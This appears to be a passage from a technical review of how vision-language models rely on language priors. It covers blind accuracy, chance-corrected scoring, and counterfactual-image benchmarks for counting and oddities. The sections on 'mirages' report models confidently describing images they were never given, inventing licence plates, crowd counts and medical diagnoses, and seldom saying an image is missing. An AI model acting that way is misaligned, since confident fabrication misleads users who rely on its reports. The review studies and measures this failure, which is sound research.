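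A single threshold for the whole benchmark barely helped, even when it was chosen to give the highest G-Acc on the test itself. LLaVA's Q-Acc went from 38.6% to 42.8%, and GPT-4o's G-Acc from 40.5% to 40.7%. A general preference for "yes" can't be the main problem, because one threshold would have corrected it. Another method divides the probability of each answer by the probability that the model gives it without an image, which should cancel the language prior. It raised the G-Acc of LLaVA-OneVision-7B from 28.6% to 33.2% but lowered GPT-4o's to 37.6%. The bias towards one answer seems to vary from question to question, and the model's probabilities without an image account for only part of it.

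Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, changed the scoring of Winoground in a similar way. They count an item as correct if the two true image-caption pairs have a higher total score than the two false ones, which raises chance accuracy from one in six to one in two. GPT-4.1 rises from 69.75% to 91.38%, and SigLIP-B16, a small model similar to CLIP, from 10.25% to 67%. Zhu and colleagues argue that the ordinary group score systematically underestimates models, since a model can pick the right matching and still get no credit. They add that fine-tuning a model on the matchings it chose would let it earn the ordinary group score on every item it had matched correctly.

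The argument is sound if we know that each caption belongs to exactly one of the two images. Zhu and colleagues present GPT-4.1 as the first model to beat the estimated human score of 85.5%, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because the human score uses the stricter rule. After correcting for lucky guesses as before, GPT-4.1 matches about 83% of items and SigLIP-B16 about 34%. These figures are well above the models' old group scores but not above the human score.

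### Fine-tuning on the pairs

Training on such groups improves models' answers to single questions without adjusting thresholds. Li and colleagues split the English part of NaturalBench in half, fine-tuned models on one half and tested them on the other. G-Acc rose by about 9 points for LLaVA-1.5 and about 10 for GPT-4o, but GPT-4o still scored far below people.

Patterns in the questions cannot explain a gain this large, because GPT-3.5 stayed at chance when Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on the same questions and answers without images, although the same treatment had worked well on older benchmarks. The models also did more than learn to say "yes" less often, since the best single threshold had raised GPT-4o's score by just 0.2 points. They most likely became better at using small differences between similar images. However, both halves come from the same photo collections and the same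 question writer, so some of the improvement may be specific to NaturalBench.

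## Answering without the image

Pairing kept the text-only GPT-3.5 at chance on NaturalBench, but many popular benchmarks don't use pairs. In 2026, much larger models still scored high on some of those benchmarks without seeing the images.

Researchers measure blind accuracy in two ways. Training a text-only model on a dataset's questions and answers shows how many questions can be answered from patterns in the dataset. Testing a trained VLM without the image shows how many it can answer using general knowledge, clues in the wording and any test questions it has memorised. Neither result is an upper limit on blind accuracy, because a better model might score higher without the image.

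### Six benchmarks without their images

In *NaturalBench*, Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5, without images, on one half of each of six popular VLM benchmarks (MME, MMBench, ScienceQA, AI2D, MMMU and MMStar) and tested it on the other half, as they did with NaturalBench itself. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the same halves with the images included. GPT-3.5 scored far above chance and matched LLaVA on some of the benchmarks.

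Some of the questions need only general knowledge, such as an MMBench question about whether the African elephant is the smallest or largest land animal. Others are easy only for a model that has learned the dataset's answer patterns. In MME, the answer to "Does this artwork exist in the form of a painting?" is "yes" 97.5% of the time, and the answer is always "no" when the question asks about furniture instead.

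MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions from 2024, leaves out questions that text-only language models could answer, which was meant to prevent models from answering without the image. The answers to the remaining questions are still skewed. "Yes" is the right answer three times as often as "no", and in questions about emotions "sad" is right three times as often as "happy". White and black are the right answer up to ten times as often as colours like purple.

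A model that has never trained on MMStar has not learned this skew. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open VLM, on MMStar without images. The model scored 26.1%, about the same as the 26.9% expected from guessing. Filtering questions one at a time can therefore remove those answerable from general knowledge, but not a pattern that appears only across many questions.

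### Descriptions of absent images

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, withheld the images from some of the largest commercial models and examined what the models wrote. They call it a mirage when a model describes an image it was not given and shows no sign of doubt. They distinguish this from hallucination, in which a model adds false details when describing a real image.

The Phantom-0 test set has 200 open questions without images, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", across 20 categories. GPT-5 judged whether each response mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of responses that did neither, and it averaged more than 60% for models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate, BYR 3342, and counted 98 people in a crowd. Asked about a celestial object,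 GPT-4.1 described Saturn, Gemini 3 Pro described Mars and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described the Moon.

The mirage rate depends heavily on the prompt. When Asadi and colleagues added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, it rose to between 90% and 100% for most models. Mirages were rarer in the companies' chat apps but became about as common there once the prompt included the line "Number of attachments: 1".

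In another test, Gemini 3 Pro was asked to diagnose missing medical images, 200 times for each of five image types. The prompt included a similar line about one image being attached. The model diagnosed diseases, including heart attacks and melanomas, much more often than it reported normal findings. Because that line gave it some reason to believe an image was attached, this result is mainly a warning about failed uploads.

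Other researchers have also found that models seldom point out a missing image. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 science questions without their images, and only 9.2% of responses said that necessary visual evidence was missing. Accuracy fell from 35.5% with images to 21.0% without them.

Whether models answer without the image also seems to depend on the type of question. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, removed the images from ten datasets and tested five models. On average, the models declined to answer 49% of questions about text in photographs but almost none of the multiple-choice questions about microscopy. The format may explain much of this difference, since a list of options encourages models to pick one.

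### The mirage score and lucky guesses

To measure how much of a model's accuracy survives without images, Asadi and colleagues define

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

Mirage scores for four models on six benchmarks averaged between 70% and 80% per model and between 60% and 99% per benchmark. The prompts still referred to an image and, on the multiple-choice medical and academic benchmarks, required the model to select an answer. A high mirage score is therefore not evidence that a model failed to notice the missing image.

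Asadi and colleagues infer that text alone is enough to answer most of the questions. However, the mirage score includes lucky guesses. If a model gets 50% of yes/no questions right without images and 65% with them, its mirage score is 50/65, or 77%, even though a coin toss would also get 50% right.

To correct for this, suppose that a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, with a chance c of guessing right. Then

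accuracy = k + (1 − k) × c, so k = (accuracy − c) / (1 − c)

In the example, k is 0% without images and 30% with them. The ratio of the two shares is

corrected score = (accuracy without images − c) / (accuracy with images − c)

which is 0/15, or zero. Ye and colleagues use this formula and call the result chance-corrected blind retention.

The table shows both formulas applied to their results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and to the counts that Asadi and colleagues give for two larger models. All figures are percentages.

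| Benchmark | Model | Chance | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no example | Invented | 50.0 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 77 | 0 |
| MMVP | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.0 | 50.0 | 66.0 | 76 | 0 |
| BLINK | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 37.7 | 40.9 | 49.3 | 83 | 27 |
| MathVerse, multiple choice | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 26.0 | 39.4 | 46.5 | 85 | 66 |
| MMMU, multiple choice | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 26.3 | 41.3 | 50.6 | 82 | 62 |
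| MMStar | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 26.9 | 26.1 | 55.4 | 47 | −3 |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 25.0 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 63 | 45 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 25.0 | 44.6 | 81.0 | 55 | 35 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 20.0 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 67 | 52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 20.0 | 37.9 | 77.8 | 49 | 31 |

MMVP consists of paired images, and its result is almost identical to the one in the invented example. BLINK tests visual perception, and MathVerse has maths problems with diagrams. Their mirage scores are nearly the same, but their corrected scores are very different.

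The correction weakens the claim in *Mirage* but does not refute it. GPT-5.1 answers almost half of the four-option questions in MMMU-Pro without images, even though MMMU-Pro had also been filtered to remove questions that text-only models could solve. Newer models can probably answer questions that the models used for filtering could not, and some of the questions may have been in their training data.

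Asadi and colleagues also report that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them. On yes/no questions this is almost guaranteed, because random guessing scores about 50%, which leaves at most about 50 points for images to add. The claim is inconsistent with their own counts for Gemini 3 Pro on MedXpertQA-MM, a set of medical questions. The model scored 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points with them, though the counts may come from a separate run.

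The corrected score is undefined if a model scores no better than chance with images, and unstable if the model scores only slightly better. On the 300 questions of MMVP, the 95% interval runs from −42% to 34%. The corrected score also requires the right chance level. For HallusionBench, which has yes/no questions, Ye and colleagues get 79% if they set chance at zero and −26% if they set it at 50%.

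Some benchmarks are hard to answer without the image. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest released model, scored 53.6% on the benchmark's 522 visual reasoning tasks and 6.6% without the media. Without the media, it passed 67 tasks at least once in three attempts but only 4 all three times, which suggests that most of these successes were luck. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models scored 34 to 61 points lower without the image on the basic version of each question.

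### A text-only model on chest X-rays

The most widely noticed result in *Mirage* concerns ReXVQA, a dataset of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a text-only Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 of its training questions, without the images. On the held-out test, the model beat every commercial VLM they compared it with and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. They chose a model released about nine months before the dataset, so its original training data is unlikely to include the test questions.

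In *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, the AI critic Gary Marcus took this result as a sign that something is deeply wrong. The result does show a problem with ReXVQA, but it is not a fair comparison between the text-only model and the others. The text-only model was trained on 100,000 questions from the same source, and the held-out questions probably share many of their patterns. The radiologists and commercial models presumably had no such training.

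Models can also do well on ReXVQA without this practice. The five models that Ahmed and colleagues tested averaged 61% without images and 74% with them. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so the models' margin over chance without images was 73% of their margin with them.

The text-only model also wrote explanations that resembled those of VLMs, and some were indistinguishable from the reference explanations. So a convincing description of an X-ray is poor evidence that a model used the image.

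### Telling a model to guess

To find questions that don't need an image, researchers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving the image out without telling the model. GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks when it was told the image was missing. On MMMU-Pro, it did better without the warning in 23 of 30 subjects, worse in 5 and equally well in 2.

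Anyone who filters a benchmark this way will miss questions that the same model can answer when it responds as if it had an image. The reason is less clear. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model responding as if it had an image uses hidden patterns in the questions, while a model told to guess relies on more obvious clues. But they tested only one model, and the instruction to guess may simply have led it to reason less carefully.

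Memorisation may also contribute. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images rose on two benchmarks when the prompt named the dataset, which suggests it had learned something about these datasets in training.

### Removing the questions that models can guess

Asadi and colleagues propose a remedy called B-Clean. Every model in a comparison first answers all the questions without images. The researchers remove every question that any model gets right, then test all the models with images on the remaining questions. The table shows how accuracy (in per cent) changed from the full benchmarks to the cleaned ones.

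| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 | 81.0 → 72.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 77.8 → 52.3 |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5 → 15.4 | 63.5 → 22.1 | 68.8 → 23.2 |

The rule removes about three quarters of the questions, but it would remove many of them even if the models were only guessing. If three models guessed independently on four-option questions, at least one would be right on 1 − (3/4)³, or 58%, of them. Ahmed and colleagues, who otherwise build on the idea of mirages, tested the rule on their own data. With five models, it flagged 61.0% of multiple-choice questions, while five independent random guessers would have flagged 69.9%. On open questions, where guessing rarely succeeds, it flagged 17.5%. They conclude that the multiple-choice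 figure is a poor measure of how many questions can be answered from the text alone.

Asadi and colleagues note that the models' ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks after cleaning. Both times, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places, but only about 5 questions separated them on one cleaned set and about 10 on the other. Gemini 3 Pro came first on every benchmark before and after cleaning.

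The size of the drop is also hard to interpret. B-Clean removes the questions that models guess correctly and keeps those where the text leads them to a wrong answer, so the cleaned benchmark consists partly of misleading questions. Its contents also change whenever someone adds a model to the comparison. For these reasons, Asadi and colleagues recommend it only for comparing the models used in the cleaning. Balanced pairs avoid these problems because they keep the easily guessed questions and add an image for which the guess is wrong.

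### Whether models ignore images they receive

High blind accuracy shows that a benchmark can be solved without its images, but not that a model ignores an image when it has one. Someone who expects a banana to be yellow can still look at the picture. Asadi and colleagues say they do not claim models never use images.

The B-Clean results are good evidence that models use the images. GPT-5.1 correctly answered 67.1% of the cleaned MMMU-Pro questions with images, although all three models had answered every one of these questions wrong without them. If GPT-5.1 had ignored the images, it would have scored close to zero by repeating its earlier answers, or about 25% by making new guesses.

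The evidence from MicroVQA is less reassuring. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned questions, slightly below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. It may have repeated the answers it gave without the image even when the image was available, but errors in the answer key or images too hard to interpret could also explain the low score.

Ahmed and colleagues give a reason why training might leave such behaviour in place. The standard training loss penalises a model for giving the right answer a low probability. They prove that the best model that ignores images has a higher loss than the best model that uses them by exactly

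H(A|Q) − H(A|Q, V)

Here H(A|Q) is the entropy of the answer once the question is known, and H(A|Q, V) is the entropy that remains once the image V is also known. For the skewed "Is there a clock" questions, the first term is only 0.14 bits, so using the image can reduce the loss by at most that much. For a balanced yes/no question, it can reduce the loss by a full bit. The proof shows that ignoring images can increase the training loss only slightly, but not that trained models ignore them.

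A model can improve through training without images and still need images at test time for most of that improvement. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry problems with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Training with the real images raised its accuracy by 23.8 points, from 17.5%. Training with a grey canvas in place of every image still raised it by 12.5 points when the test included real images. When they removed the images from the test, the model trained on grey canvases outperformed the untrained model by only about 3 points.

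Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked inside models for signs of mirages when an image is present. They labelled a response "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words when the image was removed, and "non-mirage-like" if it instead said it needed an image. They used GPT-4o-mini to rephrase each question four times. When one wording led to a mirage-like response and another to a non-mirage-like one, this gave them a pair with the same image and nearly the same question but different labels.

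They used these pairs to train probes, simple classifiers that predict the label from a model's internal activations. Across three benchmarks, a linear probe was right 72.2% of the time for Ovis2.5-2B and 61.2% for a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that used only the words of the responses reached 64.9% and 52.2%, so the activations seem to contain some information that the wording does not.

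Probes that used the difference between activations with and without the image did better, at 91.8% and 77.4%. However, the labels also come from comparing responses with and without the image, which probably makes them easier to predict from this difference.

The labels are also weak evidence that a model ignored its image. If a model uses an X-ray but reaches the answer it would have guessed without it, its response may still count as mirage-like. The probes may therefore detect when a model would answer without an image rather than when it ignores the one it has. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are heuristic and their evidence is correlational.

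They also suggest that mirages have two causes. In some cases, the model answers from the text alone. In others, it forms an internal representation of an image that does not exist and answers from that. Their main evidence for the second cause comes from VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions. GPT-5-mini classified 98% of the VQA-RAD questions with mirage-like responses as needing the image, compared with 58% of those in MMMU-Pro. On average, Ovis2.5-2B also gave the correct answer a lower probability after a VQA-RAD question than after the bare prompt "What is the answer?", but a higher probability after an MMMU-Pro question.

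The text of VQA-RAD questions seems to help the model little, yet the model often gives the same answer with and without the scan. This could be because it imagines a scan or because it tends to answer "no" to questions about abnormalities. Ben-Levi and colleagues present these two causes as a hypothesis, which researchers could test by altering the model's activations and checking whether its answers change.

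## Images that contradict expectation

The strongest language priors are strong because almost every natural photograph agrees with them. This is one reason the workers who paired photographs for VQA v2 could not find a second image for every question. To test these priors, researchers have to create images that contradict them.

A counterfactual image is made or edited so that the correct answer to a question contradicts the language prior. An example is a picture of a dog with five legs for the question "How many legs does this animal have?" In a balanced pair of natural photographs, such as one of a man sitting and one of a man standing, both answers are ordinary. A counterfactual image and its unedited original also give one question two different answers, but the original tests little because a model would answer "four" even without seeing it. Researchers therefore usually report accuracy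 on counterfactual images separately.

### One expected answer and two unexpected ones

Luo, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* that tests built from internet photographs favour the priors that models learned from similar data. Their benchmark, ViLP, has 300 questions with three images each, for a total of 900 triplets of image, question and answer. The correct answer matches the prior for one image and contradicts it for the other two. For example, a question about the tall animal with the longest neck suggests a giraffe, but the picture may show an elephant or a camel.

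For a question Q and an image I that defies the prior, the design requires that

- P(expected answer | Q) is high and P(unexpected answer | Q) is low
- P(expected answer | Q, I) is low and P(unexpected answer | Q, I) is high

Luo and colleagues used human expectations as a guide to these probabilities. They made the pictures with image generators such as DALL·E 3, sometimes needing hundreds of attempts to get one that fitted the question.

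Luo and colleagues also begin each question with a "distractor fact", a statement that points to the expected answer. They ran the test with and without these statements. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| | Unexpected answers, with the fact | Unexpected answers, without it | Expected answers, with the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.3 | 98.7 | 99.7 |
| GPT-4o without images | 0.0 | 0.2 | 92.3 |
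| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.0 | 59.3 | 84.3 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 67.3 | 61.2 | 76.7 |
| GPT-4o | 66.2 | 56.0 | 91.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 35.3 | 41.5 | 81.0 |

The second row shows that a model must use the images to get many of the unexpected answers right. With the fact but no images, GPT-4o got 92.3% of the expected answers right and none of the unexpected ones. Without the fact, it got 71.3% of the expected answers right and 0.2% of the unexpected ones.

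The distractor fact misled LLaVA but raised GPT-4o's score by 10 points. Luo and colleagues suggest that it helps stronger models by clarifying what the question is about. If so, some of GPT-4o's errors without the fact came from misunderstanding the question rather than from the prior. Some very low scores have another cause, the requirement to reply with a single word. Cambrian-8B, which scored 8.7% with the fact, broke this rule in 62% of cases. Luo and colleagues checked its replies by hand and put its accuracy at 47.9%.

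They also propose a training method, Image-DPO. It adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), which normally trains a model to prefer a good answer to a bad one for the same image. Image-DPO keeps the question and answer fixed and compares a good image with a copy that is blurred, pixelated or edited so that its content changes. The loss for each example is

−log σ(α × r(good image) − α × r(corrupted image))

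Here r is the probability of the answer under the model in training, divided by its probability under a reference model, usually an earlier version of the same model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and α sets the scale. The loss falls when the answer becomes more likely with the good image than with the corrupted one. The text is the same in both cases, so the model can't lower the loss without using the image.

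Image-DPO raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 29.7% to 34.2% on questions with unexpected answers when the distractor fact was included. Ordinary DPO reached 31.3%, or 31% when Luo and colleagues corrupted its training images in the same way. About three points of the gain therefore seem to come from comparing images, although that amounts to fewer than 20 of the 600 questions. The model's G-Acc on NaturalBench also rose, from 12.7% to 14.2%, so the method seems to help, but only modestly.

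### Neutral questions about altered pictures

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, object that earlier benchmarks put the misleading idea into the question, so when a model fails, it is unclear whether the picture or the wording was responsible. Their examples include ViLP and two sets of yes/no questions, VLind-Bench and HallusionBench. VLind-Bench has 2,576 generated counterfactual images, and the best score they list is 89.4%, by GPT-4o. HallusionBench has 181 hand-edited images, and the best listed score is 31.4%, by GPT-4V. Random guessing would get half of single yes/no answers right, so the HallusionBench figure probably comes from a stricter scoring rule, and the two scores are weak evidence of which set is harder.

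Vo and colleagues built their own benchmark, VLMBias, which pairs neutral questions such as "Count the legs of this animal" with 464 pictures across seven tasks. Each picture appears at three sizes, making 1,392 images in all. The table gives the mean results of five models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) in per cent. The last column shows what Vo and colleagues call the bias rate, the share of answers that match the expected but wrong one.

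| Task | What is unusual | Accuracy | Bias rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | one extra leg | 2.12 | 94.14 |
| Logos | a changed number of stripes, circles or other parts | 6.13 | 92.99 |
| Flags | one star or stripe more or less | 9.25 | 88.92 |
| Chess and Chinese chess pieces | one piece missing or replaced | 26.25 | 67.92 |
| Game boards | one row or column more or less | 2.26 | 93.45 |
| Optical illusions | half the pictures reverse the textbook answer | 50.87 | 49.05 |
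| Patterned grids | one cell breaks the pattern | 22.44 | 43.45 |
| Mean | | 17.05 | 75.70 |

The mean somewhat overstates the models' ability, because half of the optical illusions are originals, so a model that always gives the textbook answer scores 50% on that task. The models were right on 78% of the original illusions and 24% of the altered ones. On the other six tasks, their mean accuracy was 11.4%.

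The models might have made these errors because they didn't know the subjects, rather than because of priors. To check, Vo and colleagues showed them 66 unaltered pictures and asked what each one showed and how many legs, stripes or pieces it had. All five models answered every question correctly. This rules out missing knowledge, but it doesn't show that the models see well, since a model that recognises a puma can answer "four" without examining its legs.

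GPT-5, added later, reached a mean of 30.7%. It scored 84.7% on the chess pieces but only 4.8% on the animals.

### Asking a model to look again

Simple instructions hardly helped. Accuracy was 17.05% without them, 18.92% with a prompt to answer only from what is visible, and 19.75% with a follow-up message to double-check. On the animal images, telling the models to locate each leg before counting raised accuracy from 2.1% to 2.8%.

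Stronger hints changed the answers more, but did not always make them correct. Vo and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 and o4-mini a labelled four-legged animal and a labelled five-legged one, then warned that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.5% to 60.8%. For o4-mini, the share of answers giving the usual number fell from 97% to 13%, but accuracy reached only 8.3% because nearly four in five answers were wrong in some other way. Even when o4-mini dropped the expected answer, it usually still miscounted, so the prior cannot be its only problem.

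Tools made little difference overall. With Python tools for cropping and zooming in the ChatGPT interface, o4-mini scored 25.1%, and 23.2% on the same images without them. It used the tools on only 30% of the questions, where its accuracy was 51.6%. Vo and colleagues conclude that tools work well but that overconfidence keeps the model from using them. However, the model may have used them mostly on questions where it had already detected something odd or where zooming was likely to help, which would also raise its accuracy. Even when it used tools, it got only 8.3% of the animal questions right.

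Removing the background helped more, raising mean accuracy to 38.1% and lowering the bias rate to 35.1%. For the animals and logos, this meant keeping only the relevant object. Vo and colleagues infer that familiar surroundings make models more likely to give the expected answer. That is plausible, but counting is also easier when a picture contains less.

### Whether counting is the real difficulty

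VLMs often miscount even when no expectation misleads them. A high bias rate does not show whether a model counted badly or did not count at all. A model that can't count the 20 lines on an altered Go board may fall back on the usual 19, the same answer it would give without counting.

Models trained specifically to locate objects do much better on the same pictures. Moondream-2B, which has just 2 billion parameters, counts objects by returning the position of each one it finds, and it scored 74.4% on the animals. Molmo-72B scored 90.1% on the animal questions for which it pointed at the legs before answering. Since even a small VLM can usually see and count the legs, the difficulty of counting alone is unlikely to explain why the large commercial models scored 2%.

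Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) built *CounterCount*, a dataset of 554 pairs of images. In each pair, one image is ordinary and the other has a changed number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears or a car with six wheels. They criticise earlier datasets for large counts and ambiguous pictures, and kept most of their own counts small because VLMs count small numbers best. The main test offers four numbers to choose from.

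Sixteen models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the counterfactual ones. The models gave the usual number in 77% of their errors, compared with the one third expected from random picks among the three wrong options. Q-Acc requires a model to be right on both images in a pair, so its average would be at most 49.5%.

The two commercial models in the study, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, scored lower on the counterfactual images than the best open models, Gemma-4-31B at 64.6% and Qwen3.8-27B at 62.1%. All four are from 2026. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on ordinary images, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on the counterfactual ones. Alzahrani and colleagues switched off reasoning for all these scores, so the two commercial models might do better in normal use. When they switched it on for four open models, accuracy rose by 3.8 points on average.

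Counting still explains part of the failure. Accuracy on the counterfactual images fell from 69% when the right answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more. Accuracy on ordinary images did not decline this way, presumably because knowing the subject is enough to answer. Differences in the counts may also explain why flags are among the easiest categories in CounterCount, at 78%, but among the hardest in VLMBias, where a question can require counting every star on the US flag.

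The two studies found different effects of model size. In VLMBias, Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave the expected answer more often than the 7B version (68% against 53%) and was less accurate. In CounterCount, larger models were more accurate in every open family except Gemma-3. Greater knowledge of the world may strengthen a model's expectations, while better perception may weaken them. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how easy the change is to see.

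### Generated pictures and disputed answers

Flaws left by image generators, such as odd textures or badly attached limbs, are unlikely to be the main reason models fail on counterfactual images. In CounterCount, models scored 91.6% on ordinary images made by the same generator. In VLMBias, accuracy was also low on flags, chess pieces and game boards drawn with ordinary computer code. The failures also don't depend on which company's model made the images, since Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7 both gave the usual number of legs for every animal, and an earlier Gemini model had generated them all. However, an edited leg may still look less natural than an original one.

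The "correct" answer may also be open to dispute. Someone who sees three legs on a dog in a side view may reasonably suppose that the fourth is hidden and answer "four". Such cases may partly explain why models in CounterCount gave the usual number 64% to 67% of the time when the edit removed a part, compared with 22% to 36% when it added one. Alzahrani and colleagues say that missing parts are easier to overlook. They checked by hand that the edited regions were fully visible, which should have removed the clearest cases of ambiguity.

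They also tested whether models misunderstand the question. In a new instruction, they told the models that some images were digitally altered and asked them to count only what was visible. Accuracy on the counterfactual images rose by 4.3 points, to 53.8%, so misunderstanding the question explains only a small part of the gap.

When 25 people each saw a counterfactual CounterCount image for a few seconds, their majority answer was correct 97.5% of the time without the instruction and 97.8% with it. Individuals were probably less accurate than the majority. Vo and colleagues tested individuals on the VLMBias animals and found 93.75% accuracy on the altered ones after two seconds of viewing.

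### Oddities other than counts

Lin, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, cover a wider range of surprises. Their benchmark, ContraSense, has 4,698 question-answer pairs about five kinds of violation:

- an object in the wrong setting, such as a boat in a bathroom
- a wrong property, such as a black banana
- a wrong size, such as a cat that towers over buildings
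- a physical impossibility, such as a glass of water floating in mid-air
- a wrong function or state, such as a burning ice cube

GPT-4.1 wrote the captions and questions, an image generator turned the captions into pictures, and five people discarded or corrected the faulty ones. Each image has six multiple-choice questions, on topics such as an object's colour or what is odd about the scene. The main score, Contra-Acc, is a model's worst result among the six questions on each image, averaged over all images. If answers are marked only right or wrong, this is the share of images with all six answers correct.

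GPT-4.1 did best, at 60.0%, compared with 96.0% for people. It scored 86.1% on a matching set of ordinary images. The other seven models scored 33 to 45 points lower on the images that contradict expectation than on the ordinary ones. Like G-Acc, this score is all-or-nothing, so it magnifies small differences in accuracy on single questions. If GPT-4.1's errors were independent and equally likely on all six questions, its two scores would correspond to answering about 92% and 97.5% of single questions correctly.

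That average includes many questions that are no harder when the picture is odd. Lin and colleagues also picked out questions whose answers directly violate expectation. GPT-4.1 got 45.0% of single answers right on these, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among the five options.

They then replaced the pictures with random noise. The models still averaged about 95% on the common-sense question in the ordinary set, but did much worse on the matching question in ContraSense, which asks what is odd about the picture. Part of the ordinary score therefore comes from questions that can be answered without the image, and part of the drop on ContraSense comes from losing those points.

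ContraSense provides little evidence about the newest models. GPT-4.1 is the most recent model Lin and colleagues tested, and it may have had an advantage because it wrote the questions.

### How much rare images matter

People rarely ask a VLM about five-legged dogs, and for ordinary photographs it can be sensible to rely on the prior that dogs have four legs. Suppose one dog photograph in 10,000 shows a five-legged dog, and a model wrongly answers "five" for 1% of normal dogs. In a million dog photographs, the model would answer "five" correctly about 100 times and wrongly about 10,000 times. It would be right more often if it always answered "four".

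People also fall back on expectation when they see an image only briefly. In the study by Vo and colleagues, participants who saw an altered animal for 0.2 seconds were right half the time and gave the usual number 34% of the time. After two seconds, they gave the usual number only 5% of the time. By contrast, larger versions of the VLMBias pictures barely helped the models. Their mean accuracy rose from 15.4% on the smallest images to 18.3% on the largest, which are three times as wide.

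Lin and colleagues argue that the problem could have serious consequences in driving, where a model might rely on expectation instead of the image to tell what a traffic light shows. Their argument doesn't establish how often this would happen, and the synthetic images in these benchmarks can't measure it, because their makers chose how many would be strange.

Some of the VLMBias tasks are closer to everyday use. A chessboard with one piece missing is not unusual, yet the five original models averaged only 26% on such boards. The patterned grids don't depend on knowledge of the world, since Vo and colleagues invented the patterns. The models got only 22% of those questions right, and more than half of their wrong answers were what the surrounding cells would suggest. Tables with one unusual entry are common and could plausibly cause the same mistake.

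## Whether models fail to see or fail to use what they see

When a model answers that a five-legged dog has four legs, the image encoder may have failed to encode the fifth leg, or the language model may have received that information but relied on its prior that dogs have four legs. Both failures produce the same wrong answer, so accuracy alone cannot distinguish them. The first calls for a better encoder, and the second for changes to the language model or its training.

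### Pictures that look alike to CLIP

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) makes the strongest case that encoders lose details. It introduced MMVP, a benchmark of image pairs that look clearly different to people but are encoded almost identically by CLIP, whose encoder many VLMs use. To find these pairs, the researchers compared CLIP with DINOv2, a vision network that learns from images without captions. Each network turns an image into a list of numbers, and the researchers chose pairs whose lists had a similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2 (the maximum is 1). They then looked for the differences by eye and wrote 300 questions about 150 pairs, such as "Is the dog facing left or right?"

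MMVP uses Q-Acc, so guessing scores 25%. Of the models tested in late 2023, only GPT-4V and Gemini scored above that level. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly, so they got at least 91% of the pairs right.

The VLMs' weaknesses also resembled CLIP's. The researchers sorted the questions into nine kinds, including orientation, counting and viewpoint, and tested CLIP on each by having it match images to short descriptions. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP tended to do badly on the same kinds as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7. These correlations are suggestive, but each is based on nine data points, and some kinds of question may be hard for any model.

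Changing the encoder helped too. When the researchers gave the original LLaVA features from DINOv2 alongside those from CLIP, its score rose from 5.5% to 16.7%, and it followed instructions as well as before. They had chosen the pairs because DINOv2 could tell them apart, so some gain was to be expected.

Their results also show that the encoder was not the only problem. At the same image resolution, LLaVA scored 6.0% and its successor LLaVA-1.5 scored 24.7%, which is still no better than guessing. Both use a CLIP encoder, so most of the difference must come from the rest of the model and its training.

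### What the encoder passes on

An encoder can retain the difference between two images even when their CLIP similarity is high. CLIP computes similarity from one list of numbers per image, whereas LLaVA's language model receives hundreds of lists, one for each patch of the image. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (2024) compared CLIP with VLMs that use the same encoder. The VLMs did better, especially on spatial questions, where they reached high accuracy while CLIP was close to guessing. The encoder's output must have contained the spatial information, because the VLMs had no other source for it.

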